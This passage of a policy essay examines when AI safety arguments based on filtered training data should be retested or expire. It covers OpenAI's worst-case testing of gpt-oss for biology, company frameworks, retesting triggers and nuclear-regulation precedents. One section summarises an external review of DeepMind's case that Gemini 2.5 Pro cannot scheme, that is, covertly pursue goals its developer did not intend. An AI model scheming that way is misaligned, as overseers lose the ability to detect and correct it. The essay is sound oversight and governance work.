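OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how a developer can use an inability argument for an open-weight model. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data, but it justified the release without relying on the filters. It assumed that attackers would modify the model, built the most dangerous version it could, and argued that even this version was not capable enough to cause serious concern.

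The company's threshold was the "High" level in its safety policy, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues had trained the most dangerous version to stop refusing and to research biology with a web browser. They assumed that an attacker would be technically skilled but unable to train a comparable model from scratch.

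They compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, an outside group, ran its own tests and found the two models about equal on average. OpenAI's internal safety board concluded that the modified model did not reach High.

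Wallace and colleagues also tested whether more computing at the time of use would help. They had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer. This brought no further gain on the one test they report, a multiple-choice set on tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The result is weak evidence that a user with the same weights and a larger budget would gain little from this method. It doesn't cover better software for planning and research, which can keep improving after the weights are fixed.

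OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what other open-weight models could already do. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers, scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI hadn't given the rival models the same additional training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. That supports the claim that gpt-oss added little, but it also means the existing danger was greater than it appeared from the scores.

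None of this shows that the filter worked. After the release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the filter had any visible effect. He thought gpt-oss was about as capable as o4-mini or o3, and saw no biology test on which it did much worse. He had particularly hoped that a filter would remove enough virology text to lower the score on the Virology Capabilities Test. He guessed that the filter did very little, but put the chance of a large effect at about 40 per cent. He also thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that the model would turn out to have met the High threshold for such weapons.

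OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini can't settle the question, because it only tests halving some biology datasets, and o4-mini may have had the GPT-4o filters too. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might not gain much from training gpt-oss on more biology text, since o4-mini apparently got no advantage from having twice as much. This may be right, but it doesn't support a knowledge-absence argument. If restoring the data adds little because removing it took little away, then the model still has most of the knowledge, and the restoration premise holds only because the storage premise is false.

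### How the 2025 comparison has aged

Over time, one of OpenAI's two arguments has become easier to defend and the other harder. The easier one is that gpt-oss adds little to what other open-weight models can do, because better open-weight models have since appeared. In August 2026, *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of long computational-biology tasks, covered 13 models. The two Chinese open-weight models among them were GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. The benchmark did not include gpt-oss or any of the three rival models from OpenAI's comparison.

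The claim that the worst version of gpt-oss falls below High is less secure. The weights haven't changed, but OpenAI tested them with the training methods, data and browsing software of 2025. An attacker in late 2026 has better versions of all three. Only a new worst-case test could show whether the conclusion still holds. If the conclusion no longer held, OpenAI could not withdraw the model.

The comparison with o3 also offers much less reassurance about later releases now. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and found that it was the first OpenAI model to outscore every human expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. Casper and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general capability since January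 2026. If the gap in biology is the same, an open-weight model should have matched GPT-5.5 by about August 2026. A seven-month gap would move that date to November.

The evidence for biology is indirect, because the most detailed government test of a new open-weight model in 2026 covered only cybersecurity. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model carry out a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. By October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven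 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 12 months, then sometime between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, developers of the strongest open-weight models would no longer have been able to argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. A developer could then still argue that a strong open-weight model lacked dangerous knowledge, but only by showing that filtering had removed some of it. OpenAI did not show this for gpt-oss.

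Better open-weight models also limit what any single filter can achieve. An attacker has no reason to spend $50, or $500,000, restoring a filtered model if an unfiltered one of similar ability is free to download. Righetti and colleagues were willing to publish their Evo 2 result partly because other public models already did better on some of the tasks that matter for misuse. The cost of restoration protects people only while the filtered model is clearly more capable than every unfiltered alternative. Open-weight models are improving so quickly that this lead may last only a few months.

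## What should cause the argument to be tested again?

A company that hosts its own model can respond when a safety argument fails, but only if it finds out about the failure. It therefore needs re-evaluation triggers, which are observable events that require it to test the argument again. The triggers in current company policies mostly concern changes to the model, but four of the five premises behind a knowledge-absence argument can become false without any change to the weights.

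### What company policies require

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model, so Anthropic has to reconsider old models even if they haven't changed. The report must include test results for each model, but the policy doesn't say the tests must be new. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. The 30-day rule covers only automated AI research and misaligned behaviour, so it would not apply to an internal model that had gained hazardous knowledge of biology.

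From October 2024, Anthropic made a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so tripling both hardware and algorithmic efficiency is a ninefold increase. Anthropic's current rules on timing contain no compute trigger. Such a trigger would have been a poor guide for a filtered model, because connecting a search tool adds no training compute.

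Before October 2024, Anthropic's testing interval was three months. Anthropic (2026) found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and one round still finished three days late. Some tests also left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason in writing. A rushed test can do more harm than a late one, because a developer that underestimates the model will renew a safety argument that has already failed.

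Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. After later post-training, DeepMind checks whether the model has improved, and repeats the full assessment only if the improvement is material and could undermine the reason for considering the model safe. If Heron, the hypothetical filtered model, belonged to DeepMind and a journal published the knowledge it lacked, this rule would not require a new test, because Heron itself would not have improved. DeepMind may test more often if progress is faster than expected, and it lists external research among the things it considers, but it decides for itself when to act on either.

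DeepMind's check for improvement relies partly on general benchmarks. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* barely affected general scores, so these benchmarks would hardly detect later training that put the removed knowledge back. DeepMind says it may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities at this stage, and a filtered model needs those tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to covering a model that stays the same while its surroundings change. OpenAI tests a model again if significant new features, access to fine-tuning or the release of its weights mean the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. A search tool for Heron would probably count as a significant new feature. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of a model, and it monitors new techniques for drawing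 out abilities. The framework sets no fixed testing interval. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What the laws add

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to meet the code and California's law on frontier AI. For models covered by the EU act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further post-training, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

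OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. That exception could cover Heron for years while the literature grew, unless OpenAI counts what a model can do with a search tool as part of its capabilities.

A different commitment in the same document would help more. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For a filtered model, an accurate record would have to include new publications among those conditions. OpenAI also names literature reviews as a source for its risk assessments, but it doesn't say how often they will happen or what finding would require a new test. None of the three companies makes a relevant publication enough on its own to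 trigger a new test.

American state laws mostly add deadlines for reporting incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required reports within 15 days, and from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Incident reports are a poor warning for biological weapons, because the first visible incident could be the attack. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a developer had ignored its own triggers.

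### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Companies' rules leave open how long a particular safety case remains valid. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, examine this question for a real safety case. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way because it would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and it did not have both.

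Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved. The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which involves separating a case into claims, arguments and evidence, then searching for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if correct. They also mapped ways the model could cause harm and wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument.

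Barrett and colleagues examined how long DeepMind's safety case stays valid, starting from the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues objected that situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, also make a product more useful. DeepMind is therefore working to build abilities whose absence its own safety case relies on. They recommended that developers state and justify how long a case is valid, and that DeepMind's case include a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

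Only part of this objection applies to missing knowledge. Heron's developer isn't trying to teach it about dangerous viruses, so commercial pressure doesn't threaten the storage premise in the same way. But the developer is trying to make Heron's successors better at reasoning, using tools and helping in the laboratory, which threatens the premises about derivation, access and necessity.

The sub-argument would also have to cover more than behaviour. A virology paper can't make Gemini any stealthier, but it could supply a fact that Heron lacks. Heron's behaviour on a closed-book test wouldn't change, so its developer would need to list events outside the company, such as the publication of a dataset, as well as things Heron might do.

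Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether "the AI model" in DeepMind's case meant the language model alone or included its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. Heron's developer has to decide what "Heron" covers before it writes any triggers. If the name means only the weights, then adding a search tool changes nothing the safety case describes, so nobody has to test again.

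The reviewers used real accidents to challenge DeepMind's version of the necessity premise, which is that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established the premise. A single credible route to a weapon that avoids the removed knowledge would damage Heron's case in the same way, so the discovery of one should cause the argument to be tested again.

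A review this thorough takes too long to repeat after every trigger. It took three months, as long as the shortest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports, while Anthropic asks its own external reviewers to comment within 30 days. It would make more sense for a developer to run a quick test after each trigger and call in reviewers when the result changes or is hard to interpret.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

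Anthropic could no longer rely on an inability argument when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Three months earlier, it had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its basic safeguards because it judged the model sufficiently far below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training to make weapons. It could not make that judgment about Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 got clearly better results on some weapons-related proxy tasks. Some outside testers also told the company that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested.

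Doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was enough to end the inability argument. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards without having determined that the model had crossed it. As the company explained at the time, its policy required those safeguards both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic continued testing and said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

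The same rule would suit arguments based on missing knowledge. After a trigger, the developer should stop relying on the argument until a new test supports it. Otherwise the developer could keep using a doubtful argument until the test was finished, and would gain from testing slowly. Anthropic notes that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, so the delay would be longest near the threshold, where it matters most.

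Anthropic also had early warning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already shown some improvement on the proxy tasks. After launching it, Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger safeguards for its next top model, whether or not they turned out to be needed. Without that preparation, Anthropic might have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and releasing it with safeguards the company no longer trusted.

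OpenAI followed a similar course in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability, its highest level, in its unreleased model Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, Astra would have been under weaker controls than it needed for more than three weeks.

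Both companies were testing new models, though. Neither had to withdraw an argument about an old model because new tools or publications had made it outdated, a change that is harder to notice than the arrival of a new model. Anthropic's argument about its earlier models also did not rely on filtering, as far as its published reports show.

### Triggers for Heron

Suppose Heron's developer hosts the model, tests it every six months and wants to know which events should make it run the next test early. The delays below are rough judgements.

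| Trigger | Premise it threatens | Who would notice | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer connects Heron to a new search tool or scientific database | Access; derivation, if the tool does part of the working-out | The developer | No delay, if it tests before switching the tool on |
| The developer builds a stronger successor, Heron 2 | Derivation and necessity; storage, if the filter missed new text | The developer | No delay, if it tests Heron 2 before release instead of reusing Heron's score |
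| Somebody finds a better way of drawing out a model's abilities | Derivation; storage, if the old test missed knowledge that was there | Outside researchers and users, often before the developer | Weeks to months |
| Scientists publish a relevant paper | Access; necessity, if the paper opens another route to the harm | Specialists in the subject | Months to years, as its importance may depend on a later paper |
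| Somebody releases a well-prepared dataset on the removed subject | Restoration; storage in Heron 2 | Researchers and the staff of data-sharing sites | Days to months, by which time people have made copies |
| Heron's score rises on an early-warning test | Access or derivation, if Heron's weights are unchanged | The developer | Up to six months, or one month with monthly tests |

A developer causes the events in the top two rows, so it can delay launching a tool or a successor until the test is complete. It can't delay the events in the other rows. If it has released Heron's weights, it also loses control over tools. It can still test its own copy with new tools, but if the result is bad, it can only warn people.

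Heron's original closed-book test can't serve as the early-warning test, because the score will stay the same whatever anybody publishes. The developer needs to give Heron the same search tool and search restrictions that its users have, along with the best current prompting methods, and then ask about the removed subject. If the score rises, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows which paper or technique was responsible. The test would still miss a paper that opened a completely new route, because none of the questions would cover that route.

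The developer also has to decide how large a rise in Heron's score should cause the argument to be tested again. Suppose the test has 200 questions with four options each and Heron guesses every time. It will average 25 per cent, but luck would still take it to a trigger set at 29 per cent in about one test in nine. A trigger at 35 per cent would give a false alarm only about once in a thousand tests, but Heron would not be expected to reach it until it could answer about 13 questions in every 100 without guessing. With 1,000 questions, the developer could set the trigger at 30 per cent and have even fewer false alarms. Heron would then be expected to reach the trigger when it could answer about 7 questions in every 100 without guessing.

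Monthly tests would also detect changes sooner. If changes occur at random times, six-monthly tests detect them three months late on average, and monthly tests about two weeks late. An automated test of this kind is cheap enough to run every month. Expert interviews and laboratory trials are not, and Anthropic's experience with rushed testing is also a reason to keep them for the less frequent rounds.

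### Who could watch the literature

Anthropic says it pays threat-intelligence companies to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that affect its models. These companies could probably also look for newly released datasets. Scientific papers are harder to monitor because there are so many and their importance is rarely obvious from the title.

A word list could do the first sorting. If a field publishes 10,000 papers a month and the list flags about 8 per cent of them, as O'Brien and colleagues' list did with ordinary training documents, that leaves about 800 papers to check. In biology the share would surely be higher. A language model could discard most of these and leave specialists with a manageable number. Because neither method would reliably catch a discovery like Swanson's, in which no single paper contained the conclusion, there is good reason to run the early-warning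 test as well.

Each developer could watch for relevant papers itself, but it would have a motive to overlook them, since each one would require a costly test and might lead to restrictions on its product. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken safety cases that developers write for themselves. Developers would also duplicate each other's work, because a paper that undermines the safety argument for one filtered model will probably undermine it for others with the same gap in knowledge.

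An industry body could watch for relevant research on behalf of all its members. The Frontier Model Forum has already convened a meeting of biosecurity experts that informed Anthropic's threat models. Government AI institutes could more easily use classified information and warn developers outside the forum. Journal editors and peer reviewers often read a paper months before the public can, unless scientists post it online before review. The best arrangement is probably a joint watch by governments and developers, which editors could alert in confidence. It would have to guard its findings closely, since a collection of the most worrying papers would be useful to people who want to cause harm.

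### The risk of publishing the triggers

A precise trigger for retesting can reveal what a model is missing. If Heron's developer announced that it would test again as soon as anyone published a certain measurement, readers would learn that the measurement matters and that nobody has published it. Naming a removed fact would be most dangerous when every practical route to the harm depends on it, which is also when the safety case is strongest. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models for a similar reason, "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse", although it did say that such weapons projects frequently have one or more bottleneck steps.

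Secrecy also has drawbacks. A virologist who doesn't know what the developer is looking for can't report it, and the public can't check whether the developer ignored a trigger. The developer can partly address these problems by publishing the general kinds of trigger, the deadline for testing after each one and the name of whoever keeps the detailed list. Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar for confidential evidence, with the developer disclosing that it exists, explaining its role in the argument and, where possible, showing it to trusted reviewers.

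A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the confidential list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. The developer would need to add random text to the list first, so that nobody could find the contents by guessing. Reviewers could later confirm that the developer had not deleted a trigger after it went off.

If the developer announces a test three days after a virology paper appears, readers can guess which paper caused concern. The developer could instead run the test immediately but publish all results on fixed dates, whether or not a trigger has occurred. Restrictions on Heron's search tool are harder to disguise, because a sudden block on a single paper would show users which paper to look for.

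## Should the argument carry an explicit expiry condition?

A trigger works only if somebody notices it. If no specialist reads the crucial virology paper, Heron's developer never has to test again and can go on using its safety argument. With an expiry condition, the developer can't rely on the argument after a stated date, score or event unless it has renewed the argument with fresh evidence. Once the argument expires, the developer must support its claim again or protect people as if the claim were false, but expiry doesn't mean that Heron has become dangerous.

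Buhl and colleagues allow a safety case to include a time limit, such as two years, but they don't explain how a developer would set it.

### Date, score or event

| Type of expiry | Example for Heron | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The argument expires on 15 March | Takes effect even if nobody is paying attention | Too late if the score rises faster than expected, needlessly early if it rises slowly |
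| Score | The argument expires when Heron, using its search tool, might score 60 | Follows what Heron can do | Takes effect only when somebody runs the test, and only if the test measures the right ability |
| Event | The argument expires when somebody publishes a fact that every practical route to the harm requires | Covers changes that the test may miss | Somebody has to notice the event and agree that it counts |
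| Whichever comes first | Any of the above | Each type covers some of the others' gaps | The argument expires more often, which costs the developer more |

The last option is the best for missing knowledge, because the premises can fail in different ways. But the list of expiry events should be much shorter than the list of triggers. If somebody publishes the one fact that the necessity premise depends on, and Heron's search tool can fetch it, the argument has failed whatever the next test finds. A paper that is merely relevant should start a test. If every such paper ended the argument, it would expire every few weeks, and the developer would soon look for ways around the rule.

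### Why silence should not extend the argument

Without an expiry date, the presumption that a system is unsafe gradually weakens. Two years after the test, anyone who doubts the argument has to show that something has changed, usually without access to Heron or to the list of what its developer removed. The developer also benefits from not looking for changes, since it only has to act on the ones it finds.

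A developer can also foresee that the argument will weaken, even if it can't say which premise will fail. In the earlier illustration, the chance that all five premises would stay true for a year was 59 per cent. Over two years, at the same yearly odds, it falls to 35 per cent. To keep the chance above 90 per cent, a developer would have to renew the argument about every 2.4 months, assuming the premises are independent and the risk is spread evenly over the year.

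An expiry date that requires frequent renewal could lead to rushed work, as Anthropic found with a three-month testing interval. The developer can reduce the pressure by preparing stronger safeguards in advance and switching them on if a test runs late, so that there is time to finish it properly. Some pressure would remain because those safeguards cost money and annoy users, so the people who run the test should not also be responsible for the product's sales.

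### How long Heron's margin lasts

The numbers in this example are invented. With its search tool and the best available prompts, Heron scores 40 out of 100 on a test of how well it can guide a novice. Trials with human participants suggest that a model scoring 60 would give serious help. The developer expects better tools and new publications to raise Heron's score by 2 points a month.

| What the developer allows for | Points left | Points gained per month | Time left |
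|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth from a score of 40 | 20 | 2 | 10 months |
| Also a measurement error of 6 points | 14 | 2 | 7 months |
| Also a doubled pace | 14 | 4 | 3.5 months |
| Also a month for retesting | 14 | 4 | 2.5 months |

The error matters because Heron's true score might already be 46. The last row gives the latest time to start a new test. If the test takes a month and the developer wants the result before Heron could reach 60, it has to start within 2.5 months of the old one. In general, the latest start is (*T* − *S* − *E*) / *r* − *L* months after the old test, where *T* is the threshold, *S* the score, *E* the error, *r* the monthly gain and *L* the length of a test in months.

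The calculation assumes that 60 is the right threshold, that the error is never more than 6 points, that the developer's prompts are as good as any user's and that the score grows steadily. If instead Heron's score jumps by 10 points the day after the test, its true score could be 56, and at 4 points a month it could reach 60 within a month. The developer would start the next test a month and a half after that and get the result a month later, so it would have relied on a false argument for two and a half months. A jump of 14 points could make the argument false immediately.

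Jumps like this do seem to happen. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that would take a human programmer about 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released two months earlier. Part of the difference may be measurement error. Even after METR (2026), the nonprofit that makes these estimates, improved its tests in January, the upper bound for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate.

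The developer could hold some points in reserve in case of a jump, but a reserve of 10 would reduce the 2.5 months to zero. Combining the date with the monthly early-warning test would work better, because the test would probably detect a jump of that size within a month.

### When the pace of progress changes

A fixed interval can become too long because of progress that nobody expected when the developer chose it. For example, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice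 as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose that in October 2025 a developer could tolerate 12 months of progress at the old rate, so it set its safety argument to expire after 12 months. At 1.9 times the old rate, almost 23 months' worth of progress would have happened by then. The argument should have expired after a little over six months, or after about four to eight months across the confidence interval.

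Forecasts might not have helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had doubted the gpt-oss filter, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

METR's figure is also imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. The figure may also be too high for biology, where the results of much laboratory work are hard to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found an earlier speed-up around 2024, warns that progress may not have accelerated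 as much on hard-to-verify tasks.

METR also compared successive models, whereas Heron's weights don't change. Better models can write better software for Heron to use, but METR did not measure how quickly such software improves an old model. The finding applies more directly to Heron 2, which could be stronger than its developer planned for.

The pace may also keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could compound, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If Heron's monthly gain started at 2 points and grew by 10 per cent a month, the original 10-month margin would last about seven months, before allowing for measurement error.

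The argument should carry an expiry date, though exactly 2.5 months looks falsely precise given the uncertainty. METR said it would not be surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which for Heron would give 4.4 or 1.3 months. Leaving out the date assumes that the margin will last as long as anyone uses Heron, which is far less plausible than any of these estimates. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, it should choose a date near the short end of the range and publish the full range alongside that date.

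### Easy thresholds and worn-out tests

A developer that chooses its own threshold can easily give itself more time. If Heron's developer raised the threshold from 60 to 80, it would have 7.5 months instead of 2.5, even though Heron's abilities had not changed. A developer should therefore set the threshold before it sees the score, and outside biosecurity experts should review the reasons for choosing it. The best basis for the threshold would be a trial like Anthropic's, in which some participants plan a project with a model's help and others have only the internet.

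Even a fixed threshold leaves room for judgement when the result is close. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at the point where AI makes the company's progress about twice as fast as before. In August 2026, its public risk report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the company had plausibly exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks from the models in question were low, but thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed already. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company appeared to have crossed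 it already.

A rule that depends on whether the developer believes it has crossed the threshold invites this kind of dispute. Heron's argument should instead expire as soon as the developer can't show that the score is below 60. With an error of 6 points, it would expire at a measured score of 54.

The test can also become too easy to distinguish strong models from weaker ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours with the current tasks, because models have become too good at them. Long tasks are hard to replace. By January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If a safety argument's threshold is near the top of a test's range, a large gain in ability may hardly change the score. A threshold of 60 out of 100 leaves more room, but the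 argument should still expire if the test can no longer separate strong models from weaker ones.

A test can also miss the ability that matters. Heron might answer written questions badly and still be good at interpreting photographs of a failed experiment. An expiry condition based on the score alone would then never take effect. The latest date helps only if renewal involves more than repeating the same test, so at each renewal the developer should ask outside experts whether the questions still cover the most plausible routes to harm.

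### What nuclear regulators do

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), expects operators to reassess the safety of each nuclear plant about every ten years and judge whether it is fit to run until the next review. ONR considers ten years appropriate because standards, scientific knowledge, staff and the plant itself are likely to change within that time. The IAEA's international guide, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), gives the same typical interval. By the same reasoning, the interval for a filtered model should be months, because its tools and the public literature change much faster than a power station does.

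Besides the ten-yearly review, ONR normally expects interim reviews every one to three years, and an operator may bring the full review forward if parts of the plant are ageing quickly. ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors, adds exceptional reviews, for example after an incident. Frequent reviews don't replace the ten-yearly one, because individual reviews are unlikely to show that the whole plant will be safe for the next ten years. An early review restarts the ten-year period only if it meets the main requirements of a full one. Under a similar rule, Heron's developer could not claim to have renewed the whole argument by running a quick test after each new paper.

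The Hunterston B plant in Scotland shows why the earlier reviews are needed. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, accepted the plant's ten-yearly review and a revised safety case for the graphite in its reactor cores. After the operator found new cracks in the graphite, ONR allowed one reactor to restart in August 2019 for only about four months.

The ten-year period for British reviews is a regulatory expectation, not an explicit legal requirement, so a review is not quite an expiry condition. American power reactor licences do expire, initially after 40 years, but owners can renew them for 20 years at a time. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says the 40-year term was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not the limits of the technology. Engineers may then have designed some components to last 40 years because of that term. An AI developer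 should therefore publish the calculation behind its expiry date, so that readers can check whether the date has a technical basis.

Under American law, a nuclear licence can also outlast its expiry date. The eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, a federal rule, keeps the old licence valid until the regulator decides on its renewal, provided the operator applied in time, usually at least 30 days before expiry, or five years for a power plant. This protects operators from slow officials, but a similar rule for Heron could keep a failed argument in use for as long as a review lasted. A test in progress should extend the argument only up to a fixed final date.

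For some research reactors, the NRC has removed licence terms and instead requires an updated safety report at least every five years. This is the best precedent for critics of expiry dates, because a regulator decided that regular updates were enough. It is less persuasive for filtered models, because their developers would write the updates themselves and many countries have no regulator with the power to shut a model down.

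Updates could also become more or less continuous. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system that links the claims in a safety case to measured indicators and helps the developer revise the case when the indicators change. For Heron, these could include its monthly score and the cost of retraining it. Such a system would detect many changes long before an expiry date, but it would miss any that nobody had thought to measure, so the date is still useful.

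### Weights that nobody can recall

Expiry conditions are least useful for open-weight models, since existing copies will keep working. The developer can still stop distributing the weights and avoid reusing the argument for its next model.

The calculation is still useful before release. Shutting down a radioactive waste store doesn't remove the hazard, so under ONR's guide, reviews of such facilities have to consider their whole projected lifetime instead of mainly the next ten years. Similarly, a developer that wants to publish Heron's weights should have to show that the margin will last for as long as people are likely to use them. It would also have to start the calculation from the score of a version fine-tuned to restore the missing knowledge. If the result is 2.5 months, the argument can't justify the release.

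### A model clause

The clause below is for a hosted Heron whose last test ended on 1 December 2026. It uses the dates from the worked example, in which a new test must start within 2.5 months and the margin runs out after 3.5 months.

1. The developer may rely on this argument only for Heron's current weights, running on the developer's own servers with the search tool and restrictions in use on 1 December 2026. The argument covers serious help to novices towards a biological weapon. It does not cover successors, further training or any release of the weights.
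2. For each renewal, the developer tests Heron with that search tool and the best prompting methods known when the test begins. Outside experts approve the questions and confirm that they still cover the most plausible routes to harm. The developer records the date after which it did not consider new publications.
3. The argument expires if the measured score plus the margin of error reaches 60, or if the outside experts find that the test no longer distinguishes strong models from weaker ones. The developer may not raise the threshold after seeing a score.
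4. The argument also expires if anyone publishes a fact that the confidential list marks as essential, or if the developer changes anything described in paragraph 1. Any other trigger on the list suspends the argument until a new test supports it.
5. If the developer has not begun a new test by 15 February 2027, the argument expires that day. If a test is under way, the argument lasts until the result arrives, but never beyond 15 March 2027.
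6. When the argument expires or is under suspension, the developer treats Heron as if it had the removed knowledge. Within 24 hours, it applies the safeguards it would require for an unfiltered model, and withdraws Heron wherever it cannot apply them. It informs the outside reviewers immediately and the public on the next fixed reporting date. After expiry, it may not use the argument again until a complete new test supports it and the reviewers have accepted the result.
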